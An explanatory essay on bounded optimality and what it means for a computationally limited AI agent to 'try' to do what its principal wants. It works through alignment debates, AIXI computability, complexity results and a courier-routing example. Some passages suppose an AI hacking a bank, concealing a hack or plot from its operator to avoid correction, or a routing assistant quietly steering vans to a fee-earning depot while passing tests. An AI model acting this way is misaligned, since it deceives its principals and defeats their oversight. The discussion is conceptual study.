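# Bounded optimality and what it means for a computationally limited AI agent to try

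## What "trying" means, and why limited computation complicates it

Bounded optimality is a standard of rationality for agents with limited time and memory. In classical decision theory, an agent is rational if it takes the action with the best expected result, however much calculation it needs to find that action. A real machine can meet the standard of bounded optimality, which requires the agent's program to do at least as well in a given range of environments as any other program the machine could run.

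AI alignment is the effort to build AI systems that act as people want. One widely used definition calls a system aligned if it is *trying* to do what someone wants. Any real system will overlook good options, misjudge some of those it finds, and stop calculating before it has finished. Anyone who applies the definition has to decide which of these failures are compatible with trying and which show that the system is pursuing a different goal.

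### Alignment as a matter of motive

Paul Christiano's *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018) defines an AI, A, as aligned with an operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." H is the principal, the person or body on whose behalf the agent acts. Christiano later called this property intent alignment, to distinguish it from broader uses of "alignment".

Christiano compares an aligned AI to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to do what H wants. Such an assistant may misunderstand an instruction, fail to foresee a side effect, or foresee it without realizing that H would mind. The assistant may even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. Christiano would still call this assistant aligned, because he uses the word to describe motives, not knowledge or ability. Learning more about H would therefore make the assistant better at the job without making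 them more aligned.

Christiano adds that he means the definition *de dicto*, a philosopher's term for reading a description as the agent itself would apply it. Suppose A buys apples because it thinks H likes them, when H in fact prefers oranges. A still counts as aligned, because it is trying to do what H wants and is mistaken only about what that is. An aligned A also decides whether to ask H about the fruit by weighing how much H cares, how sure A already is, and how annoying the question would be. It can misjudge this too and still be aligned.

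Christiano thinks the definition becomes hard to apply at very low levels of ability. If an assistant cannot recognize or communicate with H, it may make no sense to ask whether the two are aligned. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, gave the example of a program that recognizes handwritten digits. The program is useful, but nobody would say it is trying to help.

Other researchers use "alignment" in ways that count honest errors as misalignment. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), a position paper on the term's competing meanings, describes a concept it calls task reliability. By this measure, a system is misaligned to the extent that its outputs fall short of the most competent ones possible, so every limited agent is misaligned. The paper distinguishes harms from incompetence, such as a model repeating falsehoods from its training data, from harms from misdirected competence, in which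 a capable system pursues the wrong thing. Making a model hallucinate less reduces harms from incompetence, but it may worsen harms from misdirected competence by making a badly motivated system more capable. Christiano's definition concerns misdirected competence. When Daniel Filan asked him in a 2021 interview how a misaligned AI would be worse than a bad employee, he accepted the comparison and said the difference was scale, since there might be ten bad employees for every human in a world where machines do nearly all the important thinking.

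Shah, replying under Christiano's post, said the definition divides the work into motivation, which means building a system that tries to do what we want, and competence, which means making it good enough to succeed. He contrasted this with an older division, in which researchers first define the behavior they want, for instance as a function to maximize, and then build something that optimizes it. He argued that people seem able to solve the motivation part, since it is easy to imagine a person honestly trying to help, but hard to imagine one who could work out the optimal behavior for someone else's goals. He also expected errors to do less damage under the newer division, because a slightly wrong objective can lead to very bad outcomes under strong optimization, whereas a well-meaning but clumsy helper will mostly cause small problems. One drawback he listed is that the newer division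 is imprecise and informal, while the older one can draw on the mathematics of expected utility.

Wei Dai, a critic in the same discussion, doubted that motivation and competence can be cleanly separated. A perfect imitation of a helpful human might consult a superintelligent question-answering machine and carelessly ask it something that sets the machine optimizing for a harmful end. This could be a failure of motivation or of competence. Shah called the imitation aligned and said that the combined system had no single motivation. Christiano answered that the combined system is not aligned in situations where the human would ask such questions. By Christiano's account, a system is aligned relative to a range of situations, so a workable definition has to specify the range.

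### Where error ends and another goal begins

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of alignment, raised a harder objection under the same post. Her example was inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer the reward function, or goal, behind a person's behavior. These methods need assumptions about how people turn goals into behavior. If the assumptions are bad, the system may infer an entirely wrong reward function and maximize it. The same code could then be described as trying to do what the user wants but being mistaken about what that is, or as optimizing something unrelated to the user. Kosoy concluded that intent alignment seems to depend on how we interpret an algorithm, and not on the algorithm alone.

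Shah thought the system Kosoy described is not aligned, though he granted that the case is fuzzy. He expected most cases to be fairly clear to someone with all the information about the situation. He also allowed that an agent's action in one state cannot settle the matter, and that its behavior in other situations may have to count. Looking at other situations helps with Kosoy's example, because a system that revises its picture of the user when the user protests fits the charitable description better than one that carries on regardless. But interpretation is still needed to decide which other situations matter and how much revision is enough.

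Christiano had already encountered a version of the problem in an exchange that led him to write his post. In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* and the discussion below it, Wei Dai (2018) imagined asking an AI to make some money. The AI hacks into a bank undetectably, not knowing that this is against the user's morals. Christiano classed the hack as a failure of competence. He would have judged differently if the AI had hidden the hack because it knew that the user would otherwise step in and correct the AI. Later in the exchange, he made the same distinction for an AI that secretly plots to kill everyone. It keeps the plot secret because it knows that its operator does not want this, so it cannot be trying to do what the operator wants.

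Concealment of this kind is good evidence where it occurs, but many errors involve none. Dai said that some errors about the user's values must be severe enough to disqualify a system, but that he did not know which. He asked for a formal definition and suggested measuring how much of the achievable value the AI would realize with infinite computing power. Christiano replied that this would describe an idealized agent with no limits on its thinking, and would leave open how the actual, limited agent behaves once deployed. The measure would also leave out the imperfect models of people that worried them both. Christiano had no formal definition to offer, but said he would be happy to adopt one that had no serious problems.

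### The reading from decision theory

Decision theory offers an obvious candidate for what "trying" means. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) criticizes the common view that an AI aligned to a single person should act to maximize the satisfaction of that person's preferences. The paper finds related assumptions behind most approaches to alignment, including training language models on human feedback.

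For example, a courier firm sends a routing assistant twenty addresses each morning, and the assistant must return a route for the van within thirty seconds. The vendor that supplies the assistant earns a fee whenever a route uses a certain depot, but the firm gains nothing from the fee.

The firm is the principal, H. A *utility function* assigns each outcome a number, higher for outcomes that H prefers. Here, to begin with, each minute on the road costs the firm one unit. A *credence* is the probability that the agent gives to a claim. Suppose that route A takes 100 minutes if the bridge is clear and 160 if it is jammed, and that the assistant's credence in a clear bridge is 0.8. The expected time is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 160 = 112 minutes. Route B takes 115 minutes whatever happens at the bridge, so A has the higher *expected utility*, which is the value of an option's possible outcomes, each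 weighted by its probability. In symbols, the expected utility of an action *a* is

EU(*a*) = Σ C(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*), summed over all outcomes *o*,

where C is the agent's credence and U is H's utility function. On the simple formal reading, A tries to do what H wants when it chooses the action with the highest EU.

The formula also works when the agent does not know U, for example because it is unsure how to weigh time against money. The agent can spread its credence over several candidates for U and average over those as well. Say a toll road saves 12 minutes, and the assistant has credence 0.3 that the firm dislikes a toll as much as a 30-minute delay and 0.7 that it does not care about tolls. The expected gain from taking the toll road is 12 − 0.3 × 30 = 3 minutes, so the assistant takes it. If the firm does mind tolls, the choice was wrong, but the assistant was still trying in Christiano's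 sense.

A *policy* is a rule that specifies what the agent does for each possible observation, such as which route it returns for each list of addresses. A *program* is the code that produces this behavior on a particular machine. The *budget* is the computation available for the task (time, memory, and, for a language model, the text it generates while reasoning). Only the policy would matter if computation were unlimited, but with thirty seconds the program matters too, because a slow program may have to return a worse route than a fast one working toward the same goal.

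The simple reading takes for granted that the agent has completed all of the following work.

- **Comparing every option.** Twenty addresses can be put in about 2.4 billion billion orders. At a billion routes a second, a full comparison would take some 77 years, and thirty seconds would cover about one route in 80 million. Cleverer methods avoid listing every route, but hardness results limit what they can achieve in general.
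- **Working through the outcomes.** If the firm cares only about total minutes, the assistant can average the delay on each leg separately. If it also cares whether parcels arrive before noon, combinations of delays start to matter. With 21 legs, each of them clear, slow or blocked, a single route has more than ten billion combinations.
- **Drawing every consequence of what it knows.** The map and the timetable already settle whether some route takes under two hours. An ideal agent would therefore have a credence of 0 or 1 in that claim. The assistant may have no way to find out in thirty seconds, and so remains in a state of *logical uncertainty*, uncertainty about something that follows from what it already knows.
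- **Weighing the cost of thinking.** The formula scores routes and puts no price on finding them, although the van stands idle while the assistant calculates. To decide whether another second of search is worthwhile, the assistant has to do yet more calculation.

The formula also presupposes that H has a utility function. *intent alignment seems incoherent*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that neither people nor institutions have one, because their urges and priorities conflict. According to the essay, an AI could resolve all those conflicts well only by working out what its developers would want on full reflection, and an AI that stopped short of this would at some point do things they did not want. Seth Herd, whose work the essay discusses, replied that he uses "intent alignment" more narrowly, to mean following a person's instructions, as that person intended them, in the short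 term. This narrower meaning suits the courier firm, whose request for a quick route is clear enough on most mornings. It helps less when the dispatcher wants speed, the owner wants to save fuel, and each gives the assistant instructions.

### A working schema

Taken literally, the simple reading implies that no real agent ever tries to do what its principal wants. An assistant that searches honestly for thirty seconds but misses the best route doesn't count as trying, and neither does one that steers vans to the depot for the fee. This definition is no use to the courier firm, which needs to distinguish between the two.

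The test has to cover the agent's choice of computations as well as its choice of route. Suppose the assistant returns route C, which passes through the depot and has an expected time of 125 minutes, when A would have taken 112. Its search may have run out of time before it reached A, or it may have spent the thirty seconds examining only routes through the depot, of which C was the best. A test that required only that the agent choose the best option it had considered would pass the assistant in both cases, although in the second it served the vendor by choosing where to search.

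That suggests the following schema, which is offered here as a working device and is not drawn from any of the authors above:

> An agent with computation budget *b* tries to do what H wants if it chooses its computations and actions based on how well they would serve H's utility according to its own credences.

The schema leaves several terms to be specified. "How well" needs a standard of comparison, which might be the best possible route, the best route any program could find on the same machine, or one that is good enough. "Selects for" implies that something in the program does the selecting, which is hard to locate in a neural network that has learned to output a route directly. The utility function that governs the search may differ from the one that governs the route, for instance if the vendor pays for the computing time and wants the assistant to stop early. The budget needs both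 a unit and a specified machine, since a phone can do far less search in thirty seconds than a data center can.

The words "by its own credences" let an agent satisfy the schema even when its beliefs are badly wrong. If the vendor had trained the assistant on doctored traffic data, so that it sincerely expected the road past the depot to be clear every morning, it would send the van that way and still satisfy the schema. Whoever fills in the blank has to decide whether to judge the agent by the beliefs it has or by the beliefs it ought to have formed from the evidence and computation available to it.

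## Why exact maximization cannot be the standard

The most demanding standard for a limited agent is to take the best available action, given its credences and its principal's utility function. For some decision problems, no program can find that action, however long it runs. For others, a program can, but its running time grows so fast with the size of the problem that no machine could finish. Even when a machine could finish, it may do so too late for the agent to act on the answer. A faster computer reduces this delay, but it helps little when running time grows so fast, and not at all when no program can solve the problem.

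### Problems that no program can solve

AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is a mathematical ideal of an agent with unlimited computation. At each step it takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. It does not know its environment, so it considers every environment that a program could generate and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Its overall prediction is the mixture

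ξ(*e* | *a*) = Σ *w*(ν) × ν(*e* | *a*), summed over all environments ν,

where ν(*e* | *a*) is the probability that environment ν answers the actions *a* with the observations and rewards *e*, and *w*(ν) is that environment's weight. AIXI looks ahead through every sequence of actions and responses, then takes the action with the highest expected total reward under ξ. It is an expected-utility maximizer whose beliefs cover almost any world.

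Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* that no program can implement AIXI. If one could, someone could write an environment that runs a copy of that program, gives reward 0 as long as the agent does what the copy does, and gives reward 1 forever once the agent deviates. This environment is itself a program, so AIXI gives it some positive weight *w*. AIXI never deviates from its own policy, so it keeps receiving 0, and its expected reward eventually falls below *w*. But the environment matches everything AIXI has observed, so its weight is still at least *w*. Deviating would earn full reward there, so it has an expected reward of at least *w*. AIXI is therefore not taking the best action, which contradicts its definition.

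Some uncomputable functions can still be approximated. A function is *limit computable* if a program can keep revising its guesses until they settle on the right answer, even if nobody can tell when they have settled. Leike and Hutter argue that any ideal of a perfect agent should at least be limit computable, because otherwise it cannot guide practical research. AIXI with an infinite future, as Hutter first defined it, fails this test for two reasons. First, it can be harder to establish that two actions are exactly equal in value than to find the better of two unequal ones. Second, the definition counts rewards only in futures that go on forever. In their example, it favors an action that gives a tiny reward and then nothing for eternity over one that gives a reward of 1 and ends the environment.

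Leike and Hutter changed the definition to count all rewards, and accepted any policy within a small margin ε of the best. The resulting agent is limit computable. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), describes another limit-computable agent, whose performance approaches the optimum on average over time. Neither result would help the courier firm much, because limit computability doesn't guarantee a good guess after thirty seconds. The ε margin also doesn't make AIXI computable in general, because for some choices of the underlying universal machine, even the near-optimal agent would have to solve the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops. Much of the difficulty comes from the breadth of AIXI's beliefs. Leike and Hutter show that a near-optimal policy is computable if the agent knows its environment and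 that environment is computable and never ends.

Hutter also described a computable variant, AIXItl, with a limit *t* on computing time per step and a limit *l* on program length. It first searches for proofs, up to a fixed length, that a candidate program never overestimates its expected reward. At each step it runs every program that has such a proof and takes the action chosen by the one with the highest estimate. It does at least as well as any program that is within the limits and has such a proof. But it may have to run about 2^*l* programs at each step, which is some 10^301 for programs of 1,000 bits, about the length of a short sentence of text.

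Planning can be undecidable even for an agent with far narrower beliefs than AIXI's. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon studied agents that know exactly how their environment works but cannot see which of its finitely many states they are in. They proved that no program can always decide whether some plan, of any length, succeeds with a probability above a given threshold. If the agent discounts future rewards, it can ignore everything beyond some distant point and still come within any chosen margin of the best value, but the exact comparison with a threshold remains undecidable.

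### Problems that take too long

If a plan has a fixed number of steps and a finite list of options, a program can find the best plan by trying them all. Complexity theory studies how the program's running time must grow with the input's length. A problem is in the class P if a program can solve it in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. It is in NP if a program can check a proposed solution that quickly. It is *NP-hard* if a fast program for it would give fast programs for everything in NP. A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as everything else in it.

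NP-hardness rules out a fast general program only if P and NP differ, which nobody has proved. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) put his confidence that they differ at 96%.

How hard planning is depends largely on what the agent can see. Suppose a driver always knows where the van is, which parcels remain, and how likely each road is to be slow. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that planning with this kind of full observation is P-complete, so a program can do it in a reasonable time relative to the size of the input. However, the input has to list every state, and twenty parcels make about ten million states because each combination of current address and parcels already delivered is a separate one.

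If the driver cannot see the traffic ahead, a plan must specify an action after every possible series of observations. Deciding whether some plan beats a given expected value is then PSPACE-complete, as Leike and Hutter note in their review of earlier work. PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. A program can work through the branches of the plan one at a time and reuse the memory, but the number of branches grows exponentially with the number of steps.

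Planning is harder still for two vans that share a goal but cannot communicate. Neither driver knows what the other has seen, so the planner cannot settle each branch separately. Daniel Bernstein and colleagues proved that this problem is NEXP-complete, even for two agents with a limited number of steps. NEXP contains the problems whose solutions a program can check in exponential time. Theorists have proved that P and NEXP differ, so no fast program can solve every case of this problem, whether or not P equals NP.

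An agent may also be unable to calculate the probabilities it needs. A *Bayesian network* is a diagram of variables, such as rain, a football match and a jam on the bridge, with the probability of each given the variables it depends on. Gregory Cooper showed in 1990 that calculating exact probabilities in such networks is NP-hard. His proof can be sketched using 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. The problem is to decide whether any assignment of true or false to a set of variables meets every condition on a list, where each condition has a form like "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". In the matching network, each variable is a fair coin, each condition is a node that is true when the coins satisfy it, and a final node Y is true when every condition holds. The probability of Y is the share of assignments that meet every condition, so a fast way to tell whether it is above zero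 would also be a fast way to solve 3-SAT.

Estimating a probability is sometimes much easier than computing it exactly. An agent can estimate the probability of Y to within a few percentage points by tossing all the coins a few thousand times and counting how often Y comes out true. But an agent usually wants a probability given something it has observed, and Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that even rough estimates of these are NP-hard. Suppose a fast program could estimate the probability that the first coin is heads, given that Y is true, with an error always below one half. If the puzzle has any solution, an estimate of at least one half would mean it has one with heads, and a lower estimate would mean it has one with tails. The program could therefore solve 3-SAT by fixing each coin this way in turn, keeping the earlier coins fixed, and checking the full assignment at the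 end.

### Why "approximately maximize" does not solve the problem

We could weaken the standard by asking only for an action close to the best. This makes some problems much easier, but for others a guaranteed approximation is as hard to find as the exact answer.

Routing with arbitrary travel costs is the clearest case. Given a map of *n* towns, deciding whether a round trip can visit each town exactly once using only existing roads is NP-complete. This problem can be turned into a routing problem by setting the travel cost between two towns to 1 if a road joins them and 100*n* if none does. A trip that uses only roads then costs *n*, while any other trip costs more than 100*n*. A program that always came within a factor of 100 of the cheapest trip would therefore return a roads-only trip whenever one existed, which would solve the original problem. The same argument works for any fixed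 factor.

Real travel times usually make the problem easier to approximate, because driving straight to a place takes no longer than going through a third one. If times are also the same in both directions, a method that Nicos Christofides published in 1976 always finds a trip at most 50% longer than the shortest. So whether "approximately maximize" is a feasible demand depends on details of the problem that a general definition of trying would not include.

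For other problems, researchers know exactly how good an approximation must be before it becomes hard to guarantee. In the *vertex cover* problem, for example, a city wants to put traffic sensors at as few junctions as possible while giving every road a sensor on at least one end. A simple method repeatedly picks a road with no sensor at either end and puts one at both. Any valid plan needs at least one sensor for each road picked, and the picked roads share no junctions, so the method uses at most twice the minimum. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of OpenAI's results, records an AI-generated proof, released in October 2026, that guaranteeing any fixed factor below two is NP-hard. Even if at most three roads meet at each junction, a fast program that guaranteed a factor below 145/144, or about 0.7% above the minimum, would prove that P equals NP, according to the complexity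 theorist Bill Gasarch in Computational Complexity's *Demaine-Gasarch-Hajiaghayi have written a book* (2026).

The same release included a proof of Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture. In a unique game, a player assigns one of several colors to each point in a network, and each link specifies which color at one end goes with each color at the other. If some coloring satisfies every link, the player can find it easily by choosing a color for one point, following the links, and trying another color if they conflict. The theorem is that, with enough colors, it is NP-hard to distinguish a network where 99% of links can be satisfied from one where at most 1% can.

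Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that this means it is NP-hard, for many optimization problems, to do even slightly better than semidefinite programming, a standard technique that solves an easier, continuous version of the problem and converts the answer back. Dana Moshkovitz, who worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, noted that OpenAI also had direct proofs for the conjecture's main applications. The limits on those problems therefore do not depend on the Unique Games proof alone.

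A definition such as "within 5% of the best" also needs a specified zero point, because adding a constant to a utility function changes the percentages without changing the agent's preferences. The courier firm's route C takes 125 minutes and route A takes 112, so C is about 12% worse. If the firm also counts 480 minutes of fixed work that the route cannot affect, the totals are 605 and 592, and C is only about 2% worse.

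### A routing problem with 25 stops

A large number of options can make a problem look harder than it is. A van making a round trip through 25 stops, including the depot, has 24!/2, or about 3.1 × 10^23, possible routes if direction does not matter. Checking them all at a billion routes a second would take about ten million years.

*Dynamic programming*, which Richard Bellman and, separately, Michael Held and Richard Karp applied to this problem in 1962, solves it in seconds. For each set of stops, and each stop in the set that could come last, the program stores the length of the shortest path that leaves the depot, visits the whole set and ends at that stop. It starts with sets of one stop. For each larger set and last stop, it tries every possible second-to-last stop, adds the final leg to the stored length for the smaller set, and keeps the shortest result. It can discard all the other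 orders because the order of earlier stops doesn't affect the rest of the trip.

For 25 stops, this shortcut stores about 200 million entries and does 2.3 billion additions, which takes two to three seconds at a billion additions a second. The courier firm's twenty addresses need about 100 million additions, or a tenth of a second, whereas listing every possible order would take 77 years. The shortcut works because the expected driving time for a route is the sum of the expected times for its legs. With a noon deadline, the path with the shortest average time to the first ten stops may be a poor start to the route, so the program has to store much more.

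Dynamic programming becomes impractical fairly soon, since each additional stop roughly doubles the work. For 60 stops it would take about 16,000 years at the same speed. Methods that exploit the structure of the particular problem can handle far more stops. In 2006, David Applegate, William Cook and colleagues used such methods to find a provably shortest tour of 85,900 points on a computer chip. An NP-hardness result concerns the worst cases a general program might face, and the route on a given morning may be nothing like them.

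Improved worst-case results can be just as uninformative. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Lance Fortnow, another complexity theorist, points out in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the new algorithm does not speed up routing, where the best general methods still take roughly 2^*n* steps. Even for 3-SAT, it has no practical effect. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm is plain exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes every input that fits in any computer's memory.

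### Answers that come too late

An agent can also fail to maximize expected utility on a problem that its machine can solve. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, define a perfectly rational agent as one that maximizes expected utility at every instant, given what it has observed. Because computing which action to take requires time, they conclude that no such agent exists outside trivial environments. This would be true even if P equaled NP, because a fast program still takes some time to run, and the world changes while it does.

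In the courier example, dynamic programming at a billion additions a second takes about 24 seconds for 28 stops and 51 seconds for 29. With a thirty-second limit and enough memory, the assistant can use this method to guarantee the shortest route for 28 stops but not for 29. Adding a parcel for a 29th stop doesn't change the assistant's motives, yet under a definition of trying that required the exact best route, the assistant would have stopped trying.

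### What a hardness result can excuse

These results mean that trying cannot, in general, require exact maximization. An agent that must act in a wide range of situations, on a real machine and by a deadline, will sometimes miss the best action whatever its goals are. Trying cannot in general require near-maximization either, unless there is reason to think the approximation is achievable.

The hardness results do not excuse any particular failure. Suppose the assistant returns route C, and the vendor explains that routing is NP-hard. That is true, but with twenty addresses and expected driving time as the goal, the assistant could have found the best route in a tenth of a second. Hardness also would not explain why the longer route passes the depot that earns the vendor a fee.

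No single instance of a problem is computationally hard, because some very short program prints its answer. Leike and Hutter make a similar point about AIXI, that for any fixed lifetime its best policy is a finite table, so some program contains it, even though no program can produce the right table for every lifetime. Hardness therefore applies to a range of problems, and anyone who appeals to it has to specify the range. To excuse route C, the vendor would have to say which mornings the assistant must handle, on what machine and in how much time, and then show that no program it could have supplied would have done better across those mornings.

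## Choosing a standard that a limited agent can meet

Bounded optimality evaluates every program by the comparison the vendor would need to excuse route C. Researchers have proposed several other standards for agents with limited computation, and the choice of standard determines which honest failures still count as trying.

### Settling for a good enough option

Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), found no evidence that people facing complex choices perform the calculations that economic theory attributes to them. He suggested that they look for an option that reaches an *aspiration level*, a threshold for what is acceptable, and take it. He called this strategy *satisficing*. In one of his examples, a person selling a house regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. An offer of $25,000 would be better than one of $16,000, but Simon pointed out that offers may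 arrive one at a time, so the seller may have to accept or refuse the lower one without knowing whether the higher one will come.

Satisficing can greatly reduce computation. Simon estimated that the next sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, can be played in about 10^24 ways. When he looked only for clearly winning positions and then checked the opponent's replies, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each of the two positions he tried.

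Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, applies Simon's idea to current AI agents and suggests judging their decisions by whether they were reasonable given the information, time and resources available. Someone still has to decide what counts as reasonable.

A threshold is a poor test of trying because it leaves room for other goals. If the courier firm accepts any route under 130 minutes, route C passes at 125, although the assistant could have found the 112-minute route in a tenth of a second. The vendor could have the assistant choose an acceptable depot route every morning and never fail the test. A threshold of 115 minutes would rule out route C, but no assistant could meet it in heavy traffic. Russell and Subramanian acknowledge that researchers could calculate the best aspiration level for certain problems, but say this work produced no general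 method for designing limited agents.

Thresholds are more useful for describing what the principal wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* gives the example of a machine-learning classifier that maximizes accuracy while keeping its false positives and running time within set limits. The courier firm could ask for the quickest route that delivers every parcel before noon. The noon threshold is part of H's goal, and the assistant still has to look for the quickest route that meets it.

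### Thinking for as long as it takes, or as long as it pays

A system has *calculative rationality* if it eventually returns what would have been the best choice when it began to deliberate. Russell and Subramanian say that AI research had mostly studied this property, and that the property has limited practical value. A chess program with calculative rationality will choose the right move, but may take 10^50 times too long. Wei Dai suggested judging an AI by what it would achieve with infinite computing power. This measure has a similar weakness, since a system could do well by it and still be useless when it has only thirty seconds to compute.

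The statistician I. J. Good proposed "type II" rationality, "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs." Russell and Subramanian call this standard *metalevel rationality*. An agent that met it would stop searching when the expected benefit of another computation no longer justified the time and resources it would use.

Working out when to stop also takes computation. *On Agent-Based Modeling of Complex Systems* (Das, 2006) describes the resulting regress using notation from the economist John Conlisk. If a problem P takes substantial computation to solve, the agent should solve a larger problem, F(P), that accounts for that computation. But F(P) takes substantial computation too, so the agent should move on to F(F(P)), and so on. Researchers usually stop at F(P) and assume that it is good enough.

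Russell and Subramanian raise a further problem with Good's standard, which they read as asking for the best combination of deliberation and action in each decision. In chess with a time limit for each move, an agent meets this standard if its calculations finish in time and select the best move that any series of calculations could select in that time. Some short series will usually happen to select the best move of all, so the standard is hardly weaker than perfect rationality. An agent could not tell which series that was without already knowing the best move.

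They conclude that the standard should apply to programs. A program has to handle many situations, and its designer must decide how it will choose its computations before knowing which situation will arise. A program that guesses luckily in one chess position will do badly in others, so luck adds little to its average performance. The program is also what the designer controls, since the machine's actions and deliberations both result from it.

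### The best program for a machine

Russell and Subramanian build their definition in five steps.

1. An **agent function** *f* specifies an action for every possible history of observations. It covers each moment in time, and the action may be to do nothing while the agent is still thinking.
2. An **architecture** *M* is the machine. At each time step it executes a limited number of the program's instructions, updates the program's memory, and produces an action.
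3. A **program** *l* belongs to L_M, the finite set of programs that M can run. Running *l* on M produces an agent function, written Agent(*l*, M).
4. The **feasible set** contains every agent function that some program in L_M produces. A function may be computable and still fall outside this set, because M cannot produce its actions on time.
5. The **value** V(*l*, M, E) is the utility of everything that happens when M runs *l* in environment E. If the agent might face any of several environments, the designer averages these values, weighting each environment by its probability *p*(E).

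The bounded-optimal program for a set of environments **E** is then

*l*_opt = argmax V(*l*, M, **E**), over all programs *l* in L_M,

where V(*l*, M, **E**) = Σ *p*(E) × V(*l*, M, E).

A perfectly rational agent maximizes the same quantity over all agent functions, including those that no program on M can produce. Because L_M is finite, at least one of its programs has the highest value, so every machine can run a program that meets the standard of bounded optimality. For example, a computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold 2^67,108,864 different programs. At least one of them plays tournament chess at least as well as all the others against a given population of opponents, though Russell and Subramanian do not identify one.

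The utility function in this definition belongs to the designer, and the program doesn't have to contain a representation of it. A test of whether the agent is trying to do what H wants would use H's utility function here.

### How the deadline changes the best program

Russell and Subramanian illustrate the definition with a machine that reads the postal codes on letters and sends each letter to a bin. It must finish each letter before the next arrives. In a small version of the model, it can choose from three reading rules. Each rule has a quality, which is the expected reward for acting on its answer, before subtracting any penalty for time. The fast rule takes 2 seconds and has a quality of 0.2, the medium rule takes 5 seconds and has 0.5, and the slow rule takes 7 seconds and has 0.7.

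A program is a sequence of rules. The machine runs them in order and, when the deadline arrives or the sequence ends, acts on the best answer it has. It scores zero if no rule has finished. This table gives the value of four programs under three time regimes.

| Time regime | Fast rule only | Medium rule only | Slow rule only | All three, fastest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline at 6 seconds | 0.20 | **0.50** | 0 | 0.20 |
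| Cost of 0.05 per second | 0.10 | 0.25 | **0.35** | 0 |
| Deadline equally likely at any time from 0 to 10 seconds | 0.16 | **0.25** | 0.21 | **0.25** |

With a deadline at 6 seconds, the medium rule is the best one that finishes. If there is no deadline but each second reduces a rule's value by 0.05, the slow rule is worth 0.7 − 7 × 0.05 = 0.35, more than either of the others.

When the deadline is uncertain, the full sequence produces an answer of quality 0.2 after 2 seconds and one of quality 0.5 after 7. The slow rule would finish after 14 seconds, which is always too late. The deadline has a 50% chance of falling between 2 and 7 seconds and a 30% chance of falling later, so the expected quality is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. The medium rule alone finishes in time in half of all cases, so its expected quality is 0.5 × 0.5, also 0.25. No other sequence has a higher expected quality.

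In larger problems, a sequence of rules can beat any one rule used alone. Russell and Subramanian simulated a mail sorter that could choose from 40 neural networks, where the slower networks were more accurate. At about six letters a minute, the best sequence performed about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware. It also performed well when letters arrived at irregular intervals, because it usually had some answer ready.

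The best program differs across the three rows of the table, even though the goal is the same. If one sorter uses the medium rule and another uses the slow rule, an observer cannot conclude from this that they have different goals or that one is trying harder. The same applies to two courier assistants, one at a firm whose vans must leave at eight and the other at a firm that pays its drivers while they wait.

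### Making allowance for slow code

Strict bounded optimality rejects a program that wastes a fraction of a second if the delay costs any utility at all. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a weaker property, *asymptotic bounded optimality*, which forgives a constant factor in speed. Let V\*(*l*, M, *n*) be the lowest value that program *l* achieves on machine M in any environment of complexity *n*, such as a delivery round with *n* stops. The program is asymptotically bounded-optimal, in the worst-case sense, if there are constants *k* and *n*₀ such that, for every rival program *l*′ and every *n* greater than *n*₀,

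V\*(*l*, *k*M, *n*) ≥ V\*(*l*′, M, *n*).

Here *k*M is the same machine made *k* times faster, or with *k* times the memory. The same *k* must work against every rival program and at every size above *n*₀. The definition speeds up the machine rather than allowing more time because each program controls its own running time. An average-case version compares expected values over all the environments and has no *n*₀.

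A program designed for one deadline may do badly with another. A *universal* program is asymptotically bounded-optimal for a family of utility functions that rank actions in the same order but differ in how much delay matters. Russell and Subramanian build one by taking good programs for deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, running them in that order, and keeping the best answer. With the sorter's three rules, the universal program does nothing for the 1-second deadline, runs the fast rule for the 2-second and 4-second deadlines, and then runs the slow rule.

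On a machine four times as fast, the universal program has an answer of quality 0.2 after half a second and one of quality 0.7 after 2.75 seconds. On the original machine, one of the best sequences for the uncertain deadline, the fast rule followed by the medium one, takes 2 seconds to reach 0.2 and 7 seconds to reach 0.5. The universal program's answer is therefore always at least as good. The factor of four comes from doubling the deadlines. To match a sequence that stops at time *t*, the universal program must finish the first program on its list with a deadline of at least *t*. That deadline is less than 2*t*, and the deadlines up to and including it add up to less than 4*t*.

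The universal program still needs a rule for when to stop. If a signal announces the deadline, it can stop then. If each second of computation reduces utility by a fixed amount, someone has to give the program an aspiration level, as in satisficing, but here the level is based on what the best program under that time penalty would achieve.

The speedup factor *k* helps to separate slow code from a different goal. A courier assistant that searches inefficiently for the best route would find route A on a fast enough machine. One that examines only routes through the depot would return route C at any speed. However, the worst-case definition ignores every problem of size *n*₀ or smaller. If *n*₀ is 1,000 stops and no customer has a longer round, an assistant could divert vans on every round and still satisfy the definition. The definition also sets no limit on *k*, although Russell and Subramanian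 would not be happy with an enormous one. A test for a deployed system would have to state the largest *k* it allows and apply to the problems the system faces.

### Resource rationality in people

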